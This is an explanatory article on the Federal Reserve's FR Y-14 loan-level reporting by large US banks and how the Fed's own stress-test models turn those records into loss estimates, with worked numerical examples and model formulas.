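# Loan-level bank reporting to the Federal Reserve (FR Y-14) and independent supervisory models

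## Why the Federal Reserve began collecting individual loan records

The FR Y-14 reports are confidential filings in which the largest US banking companies describe their loans, securities, trading positions and counterparties to the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the country's central bank. Most filers are bank holding companies, which are companies that own banks, and those with $100 billion or more in total assets must report. Older reports gave only a total for each portfolio, but much of the FR Y-14 data is loan-level, with one record for each loan or account. The Fed uses these records in supervisory models, which the regulator runs itself and has usually built, to estimate how much each bank would lose in a severe recession. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supporting Statement for the Capital Assessments and Stress Testing Reports*, the data support the models behind part of each company's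 capital requirement. The Fed collects the data in large part because it wants to depend as little as possible on the banks' own loss estimates. That reason is also relevant to the newer question of whether regulators of artificial intelligence need similarly direct access to the systems they oversee.

### Capital and the stress test

A bank funds its lending mostly with borrowed money, much of it from depositors. The rest is capital, which comes from shareholders and retained profits. Losses reduce capital first, so depositors and other creditors lose nothing as long as enough capital remains. The most important measure here is the common equity tier 1 (CET1) ratio, which is common shareholders' equity, after certain deductions, divided by risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. The minimum ratio is 4.5%. A bank with $12 of this equity for every $100 of risk-weighted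 assets has a ratio of 12%. If it then loses $5 on its loans and earns $2 elsewhere, the ratio drops to about 9%.

A capital ratio describes a bank on one date, so it can be a poor guide in a crisis. *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (Federal Reserve, 2009) reported that the 19 largest US bank holding companies were all above the regulatory minimums at the end of 2008, many by wide margins. A few months later, supervisors concluded that ten of them needed more common equity to get through a deeper recession.

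In a stress test, the Fed projects each bank's revenue, expenses and losses through a hypothetical recession for each of nine quarters. It subtracts expenses and losses from revenue to get income, then deducts taxes and payments to shareholders to get the change in capital. From these projections, the Fed finds the lowest capital ratio each bank reaches during the nine quarters. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rose to 10%, house prices fell 30%, commercial property prices fell 39% and share prices fell 58%.

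The Federal Reserve (2026) projected $708 billion of losses for the 32 banks in that test, including $625 billion on loans. Credit cards account for $203 billion of the loan losses and loans to businesses for $158 billion. The banks' combined CET1 ratio falls from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%, then recovers to 12.7% by the end of the nine quarters. Results vary widely between banks. First Citizens' ratio falls from 11.2% to 6.7%, while that of Charles Schwab, which holds little risky lending, never falls below its starting level.

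These results normally help determine how much capital a bank must hold. Since 2020, every large bank in the test has had to hold a stress capital buffer on top of the 4.5% minimum, and the buffer is larger for banks with larger hypothetical losses (Reuters, *What are the US Fed's bank 'stress tests'*, The Straits Times, 2026). The largest global banks hold a further surcharge of at least 1%. A bank cannot readily use capital in the buffer for dividends or share buybacks, so its shareholders have a direct interest in how the Fed calculates those losses.

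The 2026 results were an exception because they would not affect capital requirements, as the Federal Reserve (2026) confirmed when it published them in June. The Fed's Board had voted in February to keep the existing buffers until 2027, when it can calculate new ones with models revised after public comment. Banks had complained for years that the test was opaque, and in 2024 the industry sued the Fed to force changes.

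Tarullo (2024), a former Fed governor, counts the use of annual stress tests to set capital requirements among the most important regulatory innovations to follow the financial crisis of 2007–2009. He compares it with the two methods used before the crisis: fixed requirements, which respond little to what a particular bank holds, and banks' internal models, which respond to a bank's holdings but leave the bank to measure its own risk. A regulator could avoid both problems by running a stress test on each bank's actual portfolio, provided that it knows what is in the portfolio.

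### What a total leaves out

For most kinds of loan the Fed's models need three quantities:

- Probability of default (PD) is the chance that the borrower defaults within a given period.
- Loss given default (LGD) is the share of the exposure that the lender fails to recover after a default.
- Exposure at default (EAD) is the amount outstanding when the default happens, including anything the borrower has by then drawn from an unused credit line.

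Their product is the expected loss. The Federal Reserve's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test 2013* (2013) gives the formula for each quarter *t*:

Loss(t) = PD(t) × LGD(t) × EAD(t)

A $10 million business loan with a 2% chance of default in the quarter and a 40% loss if it defaults has an expected loss of $80,000. If a recession raises the chance of default to 6% and the loss in default to 50%, the expected loss rises to $300,000.

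Before the FR Y-14, the standard source for a holding company's finances was the FR Y-9C, a consolidated return that contains a balance sheet and an income statement. It shows how much a company has lent in each broad category, but not who the borrowers are, how much their collateral is worth or when the loans began. Probability of default (PD) and loss given default (LGD) depend on those details.

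Two banks can report the same total for first mortgages but face very different losses. For the 2009 stress test, supervisors gave banks a range of plausible two-year loss rates for each kind of loan. In the worse of two scenarios, the range was 3% to 4% for prime first mortgages and 21% to 28% for subprime first mortgages, which are made to borrowers with weak credit. At those rates, a bank with $100 billion of prime mortgages might expect to lose $3 billion to $4 billion, and a bank with $100 billion of subprime mortgages $21 billion to $28 billion.

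A regulator can estimate loan losses from totals by relating the industry's past losses in a loan category to unemployment or house prices, then applying the resulting rate to every bank. The agencies did some of this in 2009. The method works tolerably when banks hold similar loans and the coming recession resembles earlier ones, but neither condition held for mortgages. House prices were falling in a way that the banks' own loss histories did not cover, so supervisors relied on models of individual mortgages to set their loss ranges.

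The same problem appears in the 2026 results. The projected loss rate on commercial and industrial loans (ordinary lending to businesses) is 9% across all banks, but individual banks range from 3.4% at DB USA, Deutsche Bank's American holding company, to 48.5% at Morgan Stanley. These rates come from the Fed's own models, so they cannot prove the models right. They also include losses on credit lines drawn before default but are divided by the average balance outstanding, which can make a bank with large unused lines look worse. Even so, a regulator that applied the 9% average to every bank would miss nearly all of the difference between them. The range for credit cards is narrower, from 9.5% to 22.7%.

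### The 2009 exercise

The Fed and the other federal bank regulators ran the first of these stress tests, the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program, in a hurry between late February and late April 2009. It covered the 19 domestic holding companies with more than $100 billion in assets, which together held two-thirds of the assets in the US banking system. The design paper, *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), describes the procedure.

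Each bank first projected its own losses and revenue for 2009 and 2010 under two scenarios, one that followed the consensus forecast and one that was worse. Supervisors gave the banks ranges of loan loss rates as a guide. A bank could depart from a range if it had evidence, but it needed strong evidence to use a rate below the range. More than 150 examiners, economists and analysts then reviewed the submissions. They questioned the banks' assumptions, asked for more data, calculated their own benchmarks, and adjusted figures that looked out of line with a bank's portfolio or with its peers.

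How much the supervisors could assess independently depended on the type of loan. For mortgages, they obtained a uniform breakdown from every bank by credit score, loan-to-value ratio, year of origination, location and other features. Several of these features strongly predicted default, and the supervisors used them to correct the banks' estimates. They also had detailed data on credit cards, but their results were fairly close to the banks' submissions. For business loans, they started with the banks' internal ratings of borrowers and added outside measures of risk.

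The final estimate was about $600 billion of losses in the worse scenario, including roughly $455 billion on loans. The ten banks that fell short needed a combined $185 billion of additional capital as of the end of 2008. By the time the results came out in May, asset sales, changes to the banks' capital structure and better earnings than the scenario assumed had reduced that to $75 billion.

Supervisors had therefore changed the banks' numbers, sometimes substantially, but they still started from them. In *Stress testing after five years*, a speech he gave as a Fed governor, Tarullo attributed this to time pressure, saying the exercise was developed "on the fly". A bank that expects to have to raise capital if its losses look high has a reason to favour optimistic assumptions, and a supervisor who starts from the bank's estimate has to find each of them. It is also hard to compare 19 banks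 that each use a different method. In addition, the Fed's 2009 data came largely from special requests, which it would have had to repeat for the next test.

### A legal duty and a standing report

Congress made stress testing permanent in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Section 165(i)(1) of the Act requires the Fed to stress test large bank holding companies, and section 165(i)(2) requires companies to run their own tests. The Fed originally had to run its test every year. A 2018 law kept the annual requirement for companies with $250 billion or more in assets and allowed a "periodic" test for those between $100 billion and $250 billion, most of which the Fed now tests every second year.

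The duty to run a stress test did not settle how independent the models had to be, so the Fed decided that through policy. The Federal Reserve's *Stress Testing Policy Statement* (2019) commits it to models that use detailed portfolio data from the banks but avoid the banks' own models and estimates "to the greatest extent possible". Several commenters wanted the Fed to make more use of each firm's models so that the test would fit the firm better. This argument had merit, since a bank may well assess an unusual portfolio more accurately than a model fitted to the whole industry does. But if the Fed had accepted it in every case, two banks with the same loans could have had different capital requirements because one bank's model produced more optimistic estimates.

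The reports came out of a related programme, the Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review, in which the Fed reviewed the capital plans of the same 19 companies in early 2011. It was concerned that many banks had paid large sums to shareholders in the years before the crisis without considering how a long downturn would affect them. That September, the Federal Reserve's *Capital Plans; Proposed Agency Information Collection Activities* (2011) proposed two new forms to support the review. On the annual FR Y-14A, banks would submit their own projections of losses, revenue and capital, and explain their methods. On the quarterly FR Y-14Q, they would submit detailed data on their holdings, which the Fed could put into its own models.

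The first FR Y-14Q was only partly loan-level. For mortgages, cards and other retail lending, the Fed proposed to collect data by segment, grouping loans with shared risk characteristics. It also asked banks how much extra burden they would face if they had to report individual loans for some portfolios.

The Federal Reserve was using the new data in its supervisory models within months. In its instructions for the 2012 review, the Federal Reserve (2011) told banks that it would use the FR Y-14Q as input to its stress test models. The 19 companies had to file that form by December 15, 2011 and the FR Y-14A by January 9, 2012. The Federal Reserve's *Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review 2012* (2012), published that March, describes the projections it made from these filings. Given these dates, the 2012 review was the first stress test in which the models could have used FR Y-14 data. Tarullo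 later called the development of independent supervisory models perhaps the most important improvement since 2009.

Eleven smaller holding companies also submitted capital plans that year, but the Fed asked them for less data, reasoning that they might need time to build the systems required for a separate supervisory test. Its staff compared these banks' own stress results with past performance and with peers, rather than running an independent stress test. This was closer to how supervisors had worked in 2009.

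The Federal Reserve then began collecting records on individual retail loans in 2012. Its *OMB Supporting Statement for the Capital Assessments and Stress Testing information collection* proposed a monthly form, the FR Y-14M, to take effect on June 30 of that year. The form replaced several of the quarterly retail worksheets with records on individual mortgages, home equity loans and credit card accounts. In the same revision, the Fed added items to the quarterly corporate loan report so that it could derive a probability of default independently of the bank.

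By the 2013 test, the Fed had a new or substantially changed credit card model that forecast a probability of default (PD) for each loan in the monthly report. Corporate loans were harder to model. The Fed could use a borrower-specific PD for publicly traded companies, but for other borrowers it still started from the bank's internal rating, converted to a common scale.

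## What the FR Y-14 reports contain

The level of detail in the FR Y-14 reports varies by type of business. The reports are divided into schedules, each covering one kind of exposure. Some schedules have a row for every loan. Others have totals for groups of loans, measures of how a trading book would respond to price changes, or the bank's own forecasts. The Fed can do more of its own modelling with some of these data than with others.

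### Totals, segments and single loans

If a bank reports only that it has $10 billion of car loans, the Fed can do little more than multiply that total by an industry loss rate.

The bank could instead divide the loans into segments. One segment might contain loans in the Midwest, made between one and two years ago, to borrowers with credit scores below 620. The bank would report that these borrowers owe $85 million, of which $4 million is overdue. The Fed could then apply a higher loss rate to this segment than to loans to more creditworthy borrowers. At the finest level of detail, the bank would report each loan separately. One entry might show that a borrower with a credit score of 604 owes $14,200 on a loan made 17 months ago.

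Segments hide differences in any characteristic that the bank did not use to form them. For example, a segment might contain two mortgages, each on a house worth $200,000. One borrower owes $120,000 and the other owes $200,000, so together they owe 80% of the houses' value. If house prices fall 30%, the houses are together worth $280,000 against debts of $320,000, a shortfall of $40,000 when calculated from the segment totals. But the second loan alone is $60,000 short, and the extra value in the first house can't be used to repay it. The segment calculation therefore understates the shortfall by a third.

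Narrower segments would help, but their number grows quickly. Five bands of credit score, five of loan age and six regions make 150 segments. Adding six bands of loan-to-value ratio makes 900.

The FR Y-14 reports mix these levels:

| Part of the reports | What one entry describes |
|---|---|
| Mortgages and home equity (FR Y-14M) | A loan or credit line |
| Credit cards (FR Y-14M) | An account |
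| Corporate and commercial property loans (FR Y-14Q, Schedule H) | A loan or credit line |
| Securities (FR Y-14Q, Schedule B) | A holding of one security |
| Car, small business and other retail loans (FR Y-14Q, Schedule A) | A segment |
| Trading (FR Y-14Q, Schedule F) | A type of risk or holding across the trading book |
| Counterparties (FR Y-14Q, Schedule L) | Mostly one trading partner |
| Revenue and balances (FR Y-14Q, Schedules G and M) | A total for a category |
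| Projections (FR Y-14A) | A line of the bank's accounts in a future quarter |

### Mortgages and credit cards

The monthly form has the most detail on households. The Federal Reserve's *FR Y-14M* page lists what it covers, which is first-lien mortgages, home equity loans and credit lines, and credit cards, all in the United States. If a borrower defaults and the lender sells the house, the first-lien lender is repaid first and a home equity lender is usually second.

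Another schedule, address matching, lets the Fed link two loans on the same house. Suppose a house is worth $400,000 and its owner has a first mortgage of $280,000 and a home equity loan of $80,000. The home equity loan is only 20% of the house's value, but the two loans together are 90%. If the price falls 30%, to $280,000, a sale would bring in just enough to repay the first lender, before selling costs, and leave nothing for the second.

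Banks send the mortgage data by the 30th of the following month, as a text file with fields separated by vertical bars. A draft for September 2022 of the Federal Reserve's *Instructions for the Capital Assessments and Stress Testing information collection* takes about 80 pages to define the fields for a first-lien loan.

The table below shows 14 of those fields for an invented mortgage, with entries in plain words instead of codes. The borrower bought a $300,000 house in 2022, later struggled with the payments and eventually lost the house.

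| Field | Entry | Use to a modeller |
|---|---|---|
| Origination date | May 2022 | Gives the loan's age and the market in which the lender made it |
| Loan-to-value ratio at origination | 80% | Shows how far the price could fall before a sale would not cover the debt |
| Property ZIP code | A code in Phoenix | Links the loan to local house prices and unemployment |
| Credit score at origination | 645 | Summarises past repayment; borrowers with low scores default more often |
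| Housing cost as a share of income at origination | 34% | Indicates how hard a loss of income would hit the borrower |
| Index for an adjustable rate | A market interest rate | Shows how the payment would change in a given scenario |
| Unpaid principal balance | $232,000 | Is the starting point for exposure at default (EAD) |
| Workout type | Loan modification | Shows that the bank has eased the terms |
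| Step modification flag | Yes | Shows that the reduced interest rate will go back up in stages |
| Loss mitigation performance status | Active, nonperforming | Shows that the borrower is behind even with help |
| Total debt at involuntary termination | $250,000 | Is the amount owed when the loan ended in default |
| Sales price of the property | $220,000 | Shows what the house was worth in a forced sale |
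| Net recovery amount | $195,000 | Is what the lender got back after costs |
| Credit enhanced amount | $0 | Shows any payment from mortgage insurance or a similar guarantee |

The entries from origination mostly stay the same for the life of the loan, while the balance and the workout fields can change every month. The last four fields stay empty unless the loan ends in default. In this case, the lender lost $55,000 of the $250,000 it was owed, so the loss given default (LGD) was 22%. These figures can take a long time to arrive, so the Federal Reserve has banks keep reporting such a loan for up to 24 months after it ends. Without these figures, a modeller would know which loans had defaulted but not how much the lenders lost.

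Credit scores are useful for comparing banks only if they mean the same thing at each bank. The Federal Reserve (2012) originally specified a FICO score, a widely used American credit score, on a scale from 350 to 850. Under later instructions, banks may report other scores that any commercial lender can buy, if the Fed can get enough information from the vendor to judge how well the score works. Banks may not report scores they developed for their own use.

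Even simple entries can depend on a reporting rule. In June 2020, when many borrowers had paused their payments because of the pandemic, the Federal Reserve told banks to keep reporting a home equity loan's pre-pause status until the pause ended. A borrower who had been up to date could therefore still appear up to date while paying nothing. The rule made the data consistent across banks, but a modeller who did not know about it could easily have underestimated how many households were in financial trouble.

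The first-lien schedule also includes mortgages that a bank services for other owners. The bank collects the payments and handles defaults on these loans but would not normally bear the losses. Including them gives the Fed more evidence about how mortgages perform.

Each credit card record describes one account and includes a field showing whether the bank has agreed to share losses on it with another company, such as a retailer whose name is on the card. Banks also fill in a table for the whole card portfolio, including income items that they do not track by account.

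### Corporate loans

The quarterly form covers a much wider range of business. The Federal Reserve's *FR Y-14Q* page lists twelve schedules, and the wholesale schedule contains individual records for corporate loans (H.1) and commercial real estate loans (H.2).

Whether a business loan appears in H.1 depends partly on how the bank manages its risk. The 2012 corporate loan instructions in the Federal Reserve's *FR Y-14 Q* limit the schedule to loans that the bank grades with its commercial rating system. Many small business loans have no such grade because the bank uses an automated score or watches for late payments instead. Banks report those loans in the retail segments. Each bank uses its own definition of a small business loan, so two banks could report similar loans at different levels of detail.

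The same instructions set a minimum size of $1 million, measured by committed balance, the most the bank has agreed to lend. A company with an unused $2 million credit line therefore appears in the schedule, but one with a fully drawn $900,000 loan does not. The Federal Reserve's *FR Y-14Q* (2012) instructions for commercial real estate set the same minimum.

The next table shows part of an invented H.1 record, for a manufacturer with a $10 million credit line.

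| Field | Entry | Use to a modeller |
|---|---|---|
| Line reported on the FR Y-9C | Commercial and industrial loans | Connects the record to a total on the company's balance sheet |
| Origination date | June 2024 | Gives the age of the agreement |
| Committed balance | $10 million | Is the most the borrower could owe under the agreement |
| Drawn balance | $4 million | Shows current debt, and that the borrower could draw another $6 million |
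| Interest rate | 7.5% | Helps to project income, and hints at how risky the bank thought the loan |
| Internal rating | BB on the bank's scale | Gives the bank's view of the chance of default |
| Borrower's net sales | $60 million | Shows the size of the business behind the debt |
| Borrower's short-term debt | $5 million | Shows how much the borrower must soon repay or refinance |
| Borrower's long-term debt | $20 million | Shows how heavily the borrower relies on debt |
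| Security type | Equipment | Identifies what the bank could sell after a default |
| Lien status | First | Shows whether other lenders have an earlier claim |
| Collateral market value | $7 million | Helps to estimate loss given default (LGD) |
| Cumulative charge-offs | $0 | Shows how much of the loan the bank has already written off |
| Modified for a borrower in difficulty | No | Indicates whether the bank has already had to ease the terms |

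Some of these entries, such as the committed balance, are facts that an examiner could check against a contract or ledger. The internal rating is an estimate that the bank produces with its own model or judgement. Banks also use different scales, so a BB at one bank may not mean the same as a BB at another. An entry can contain more than one rating. For example, a credit with half its value rated A and half rated C appears as "A:0.5;C:0.5" in Suade's *rating*, a page from a data standard for financial firms that refers to the FR Y-14Q for details.

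The borrower's financial accounts, reported in 31 fields of H.1 (numbers 52 to 82), help a modeller rely less on that rating. A borrower with falling sales and a large debt to refinance looks risky whatever grade the bank has given it. But these figures are only as reliable as what the borrower gives the bank, and a bank may leave a field blank if it does not have the information.

Collateral values need similar caution. The Federal Reserve's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice published in May, tells banks how to report collateral that they do not regularly revalue. Starting with the report for December 31, 2026, they must give its value when they made the loan. For a five-year-old loan secured by specialised machinery, that figure could be well above what the machinery would sell for now. The same notice adds fields to H.1, including one on whether the borrower has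 broken a financial condition of the loan.

Accounting choices can also affect a bank's reported balance. The 2011 corporate instructions in the Federal Reserve's *FR Y-14Q* tell banks to subtract amounts they have written off, but not the reserves they hold against an impaired loan. Banks report write-offs and reserves in separate fields. If the Fed had let banks subtract reserves, two banks with the same loan could have reported different balances only because one was more pessimistic.

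### Other retail loans, securities and totals

Schedule A of the quarterly form covers most of the remaining household and small business lending, including car loans, other consumer loans and mortgages abroad. Banks group these loans into segments and report summary variables for each segment, such as the amount of new lending. In an example from the Federal Reserve's answers to banks' questions, ten new loans of $10 each appear as $100. Other answers show that the variables for car loans also include the bank's own figures for probability of default (PD) and loss given default (LGD). A segment can therefore be less detailed than a loan record and depend more on the bank's judgement.

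Some lending does not fit any of the main schedules. In 2020 the government guaranteed emergency loans to small businesses under the Paycheck Protection Program and told banks to skip their usual loan approval process. Because banks had neither scored nor rated these loans, one bank asked whether to report them in the small business segments or in H.1. The Federal Reserve replied that for the second quarter of 2020 they belonged in neither, and that banks should report only the balances, in a supplemental schedule for loans the main schedules don't cover.

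The securities data are as detailed as the mortgage data. The Federal Reserve's *FR Y-14Q Schedule B.1 Securites 1* form has a row for each holding, with its cost, its market value and the way the bank accounts for it. Each row also includes a standard public identification code, which a typical business loan lacks. The Fed can use this code to look up the issuer, the maturity and often a market price from other sources, so it has less need to rely on the bank's description.

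The other quarterly schedules mostly cover the company as a whole, including its capital, its revenue before it sets money aside for bad loans, and its operational losses, such as those from fraud or lawsuits. The balances schedule contains totals for each kind of loan and reconciles them with the FR Y-9C, which may reveal whether a bank has left a block of loans out of its detailed records.

### Trading positions and counterparties

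In Schedule F, banks report how much the value of the trading book would change if market prices moved, for most kinds of position. They do not list their trades.

The simplest of these measures is a sensitivity, the gain or loss from a small change in one price or rate. If a bank would lose $2 million for every 0.01 percentage point rise in interest rates, the Fed can estimate that a one percentage point rise would cost the bank $200 million.

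This calculation assumes that losses grow in proportion to the price change, which is often wrong for options. A bank that has sold protection against a fall in share prices might lose $1 million if prices drop 1%. If they drop 20%, it might lose $70 million rather than the $20 million the calculation gives, because buyers use the protection much more in a large fall. For positions like these, banks fill in a profit-and-loss grid. They revalue the positions after a range of larger price changes, sometimes combined with changes in volatility, and report each gain or loss. The Fed can then find the entries closest to its scenario.

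A grid's great advantage is that a few dozen entries can summarize many thousands of trades. But sensitivities and grids are results from the bank's pricing models, so any error in those models carries over into the Fed's estimate. With a list of trades, the Fed could work out the value of each one itself. The results are also net figures, so a gain on one trade cancels a loss on another, and the Fed cannot tell from the total whether the two would offset each other in a crisis.

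Not everything in Schedule F takes this form. For private equity, banks report the size of their holdings by industry group.

The timing also differs from that of the loan schedules. For most quarters, banks report their trading positions as of the last day of the quarter. For the fourth quarter, the Federal Reserve picks a date between October 1 and March 1 and has until March 1 to announce it. A bank that wanted to improve its result by reducing its risk for a single day would have trouble knowing which day to choose. However, a bank can normally use the date of its own weekly risk report if that falls in the same week as the Federal Reserve's date.

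Schedule L covers counterparties, the other parties to a bank's derivatives and similar contracts. Because a counterparty may fail and not pay what it owes, banks lower the value of their derivatives by an amount called the credit valuation adjustment (CVA). On the Federal Reserve's *FR Y-14Q Counterparty Form* (2019), each bank names the largest counterparties that together account for 95% of its total CVA. For each one, it gives the country, the industry, any internal and external ratings, and the exposure both today and after the scenario's market shock. The bank itself again calculates the exposure after the shock. The Fed can use these data to see which failures would hurt a bank most. It can also add up what the same hedge fund or insurer owes several banks, which no single bank could do.

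### The bank's own projections

Banks use the FR Y-14A to report projections they make under the Fed's scenarios and sometimes under a scenario of their own. The report contains no loan records. The Federal Reserve's *FR Y-14A* page lists five schedules. The summary schedule contains the main projections, and the other four cover the scenarios, the instruments that make up the bank's capital, operational risk and changes in its business plans.

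For the 2026 test, banks had until April 5 to submit their projections, which start from the bank's position on December 31, 2025. For each projected quarter, the bank must apply the capital rules that will be in effect then, as the Federal Reserve explained to a bank that asked about a rule taking effect in April 2026.

The annual and quarterly forms can describe the same business in different ways. In Schedule F of the quarterly form, a bank reports how its trading book responds to price changes. On the annual form, the FR Y-14A, it reports the total trading and counterparty loss it expects from the scenario. A large gap between the Fed's estimate and the bank's does not by itself show which is better, but Fed staff can look for the reason in the bank's account of its methods.

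### Which companies and portfolios must report

A company must file once its total assets average $100 billion or more over four quarters. Filers include American bank holding companies, the American holding companies of foreign banks, and some savings and loan holding companies, which own institutions that specialise in home lending. According to the Federal Reserve's notice of May 2026, 35 companies file the annual and quarterly forms, and 33 of them also file the monthly one. The other two presumably don't because they do little mortgage or credit card lending.

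New filers get extra time. A company that reaches the threshold at the end of September must prepare its first monthly records for December, but it can send them in March, together with those for January and February.

A company does not have to complete every schedule. Many apply only to material portfolios, and the test for this depends on the company's size and on its Tier 1 capital, which is common equity tier 1 (CET1) plus a few other instruments such as certain preferred shares. For a company in Category I, the group of American banks that regulators consider most important to the global financial system, a portfolio is material if it passes either of two tests:

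- Its balance averages more than $5 billion over four quarters.
- Its ratio to Tier 1 capital averages more than 5% over four quarters.

Suppose a Category I company has $200 billion of Tier 1 capital, and its car loans were $4.6 billion, $4.9 billion, $5.2 billion and $5.5 billion at the end of the four quarters to June 30. The average is $5.05 billion, which is above the $5 billion threshold, so the company must file the car loan schedule for September 30. The loans are only about 2.5% of its capital, but meeting either test is enough. A Category I company with $60 billion of Tier 1 capital would have to file at a lower balance, because 5% of its capital is $3 billion. In general, the percentage test matters only for companies with less than $100 billion of Tier 1 capital.

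The draft instructions for 2022 apply the same limits to Categories II and III, which contain other very large or complex companies. For Category IV, which contains the rest, the percentage limit is 10% instead of 5%. A Category IV company with $15 billion of Tier 1 capital would have to report a portfolio averaging more than $1.5 billion, rather than $750 million.

Under the 2011 instructions in the Federal Reserve's *Securities Risk* document, the Fed will assign a loss consistent with the stress test scenario to any immaterial portfolio that a company does not report. A company may report such a portfolio voluntarily, and might want to if it believes its loans are safer than the Fed would otherwise assume.

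## How a loan record becomes a loss estimate

In a stress test, the Fed first uses years of old FR Y-14 records to estimate how default rates and losses change with the economy. It then uses banks' current records and the scenario to project losses for each of the nine quarters. It sums the losses for each portfolio and combines them with projected revenue to find the change in each bank's capital.

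For most lending, including mortgages, credit cards, car loans and corporate loans, the Fed projects probability of default (PD), loss given default (LGD) and exposure at default (EAD) separately. For some other categories, such as small business loans, it projects net charge-offs (the amounts banks write off less what they later recover) directly from economic conditions and the makeup of the portfolio, according to the Federal Reserve's *Overview of Modeling Framework*.

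In October 2025, the Federal Reserve's *Proposed Model Changes for 2026 Stress Test* (2025) set out new versions of many of the models, including those for first-lien mortgages and corporate loans. The Fed then decided to run the 2026 test mostly with the 2025 models while it reviewed public comments. The Federal Reserve's *2026 Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026) lists three notable updates, none of them to the first-lien, corporate or main trading models. On September 30, 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) announced that its Board had finalized changes to make the test more transparent and the resulting capital requirements less volatile. The proposed rules described below date from October 2025, and the final versions may differ.

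### Estimating a model from past records

The Fed uses past account records to build its credit card model. Each month the FR Y-14M gives the credit score, credit limit, balance and payment status of every account. With many years of these reports, a modeller can see which accounts later defaulted and what the economy was like at the time. A statistical procedure then finds the coefficients that best relate defaults to economic conditions.

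The 2025 version of this model used no data from 2020 or later. The Federal Reserve proposed to re-estimate it on records from June 2013 to June 2023, using every bank that had reported for at least 12 consecutive months in that period. These records include the pandemic, when unemployment jumped but government support helped many households keep paying their credit card bills. If the Fed treated 2020 like any other year, the re-estimated model would show little effect of unemployment on defaults and would project small losses in almost any scenario.

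The proposed solution is an extra term that applies only in 2020 and 2021. In simplified form:

PD = F(a + b × ΔU + c × P × ΔU + other terms)

ΔU is the change in the unemployment rate, P is 1 during the pandemic years and 0 otherwise, and F converts the sum into a probability. The effect of unemployment is *b* in normal times and *b* + *c* in the pandemic. Since P is 0 in a hypothetical future recession, the Fed can project losses with *b* alone.

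This involves a judgement about the future as well as the data. If the government supported households just as generously in the next recession, the model would overstate losses. But a bank that had enough capital only with such support would not be very safe, so the Fed has a good reason to leave that support out.

FR Y-14 records are often not enough to estimate losses. The monthly form began in 2012, after the worst of the housing crisis, so a mortgage model that covers that crisis needs data from elsewhere. For corporate loans, the Fed has used default probabilities from an outside vendor. Global Credit Data, a consortium of more than 50 banks, pools records of defaults and recoveries. In *Federal Reserve references GCD Data in Supervisory Stress Test Model Documentation* (2025), it claims that the Fed also checks its corporate loss-given-default (LGD) model against the consortium's data.

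### First-lien mortgages

A mortgage borrower usually misses a few payments before defaulting, and may catch up instead. The Fed's first-lien model therefore follows each loan in Schedule A of the FR Y-14M as it moves between payment states, such as current, delinquent, in default and paid off.

The calculation for one quarter is:

pⱼ(t+1) = Σᵢ pᵢ(t) × Tᵢⱼ(t)

Here pᵢ(t) is the probability that the loan is in state *i* in quarter *t*, and Tᵢⱼ(t) is the probability that a loan in state *i* moves to state *j* by the next quarter. The formula adds up the probabilities of every way the loan could reach state *j*. Tᵢⱼ(t) depends on the loan's fields and on the scenario.

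Suppose that the probabilities for one loan are as follows (these figures are invented):

| State now | Current next quarter | Delinquent next quarter | In default next quarter | Paid off next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 94% | 4% | 0% | 2% |
| Delinquent | 30% | 45% | 23% | 2% |

A loan that starts out current has a 4% chance of being delinquent after one quarter and no chance of being in default. Its chance of defaulting is 0.92% in the second quarter (23% of 4%) and 1.28% in the third (23% of 5.56%, its chance of being delinquent at the end of the second). A loan that starts out delinquent has a 23% chance of defaulting in the first quarter. The reported payment status can therefore matter far more than most other fields. In a real projection, the probabilities of moving from one status to another would also worsen as unemployment rose and house prices fell.

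House prices enter mainly through the loan-to-value ratio, which the Fed can update from the original figures:

Current loan-to-value = balance ÷ (value at origination × change in house prices since then)

A borrower who bought a $300,000 house in Phoenix might still owe $232,000 on the mortgage. If local prices have risen 10% since the purchase, the house is worth $330,000 and the loan-to-value ratio is 70%. The 30% fall in the 2026 scenario would reduce the house's value to $231,000 and raise the ratio to just over 100%, so selling the house would no longer cover the loan.

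The assumption that Phoenix prices fall by exactly 30% is debatable. In the 2025 model, the Fed projected local house prices and unemployment from their past relationship with the national figures, so places hit harder in earlier recessions got a harsher scenario. If Phoenix prices had fallen by 40%, the ratio on this loan would have reached 117%. The Fed proposed instead to apply the national change everywhere, because the worst-hit places differ from one recession to the next. Every local house price index would fall by the same percentage, and every local unemployment rate would rise by the same number of percentage points. With a national rise of 5.5 points, a county at 3% would go to 8.5% and a county at 6% to 11.5%. The Fed would still use local data to estimate the model.

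To project LGD, the Fed first estimates how long a lender takes to sell the property after a default. It then uses this time, along with features of the loan and the scenario, to project the share of the debt that the lender loses:

LGD = g(time to liquidation, loan and borrower fields, scenario)

Delay is costly because an empty house deteriorates and the lender pays taxes and maintenance. The 2025 model predicted the delay for each loan separately, using its credit score, loan-to-value ratio, local unemployment and other variables. This was complicated, and the variables made little difference to the result. The model also predicted longer delays than lenders had experienced in recent years, which made the projected losses too high.

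The Federal Reserve therefore proposed a single liquidation time for all loans, set at the 75th percentile for liquidations between 2005 and 2019. Three-quarters of those liquidations took no longer, so the assumption is still cautious. The Fed left out the pandemic because foreclosure bans had made delays unusually long. It also proposed to stop counting unpaid interest and the cost of waiting for sale proceeds as part of the mortgage loss, since its revenue projections may already include them.

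Suppose that after the price fall the lender sells the Phoenix house at a further 10% discount, for $207,900, and spends $15,000 on the sale. It recovers $192,900 of the $232,000 debt and loses $39,100, so the LGD is 17%. With a 1.28% chance of default in the third quarter, the expected loss for that quarter is about $500. The Fed repeats this kind of calculation for each mortgage and each quarter.

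### Corporate loans

The corporate model uses Schedule H.1 of the FR Y-14Q. Companies default less often than households and their loans vary more, so there are fewer comparable cases to learn from. In the October 2025 version, the Fed would group borrowers into broad classes of credit rating and estimate a separate relationship for each class:

PD(r, t) = f_r(S(t))

LGD(t) = g(S(t))

Here *r* is the rating class and S(t) is the BBB spread, the extra interest investors demand on BBB-rated corporate bonds over government bonds. BBB is the lowest investment-grade rating. The spread widens when investors expect more defaults, and it is the main economic variable in both equations, which are shown here without smaller terms. The Fed still converts the bank's internal rating to a common scale to place a borrower in a class.

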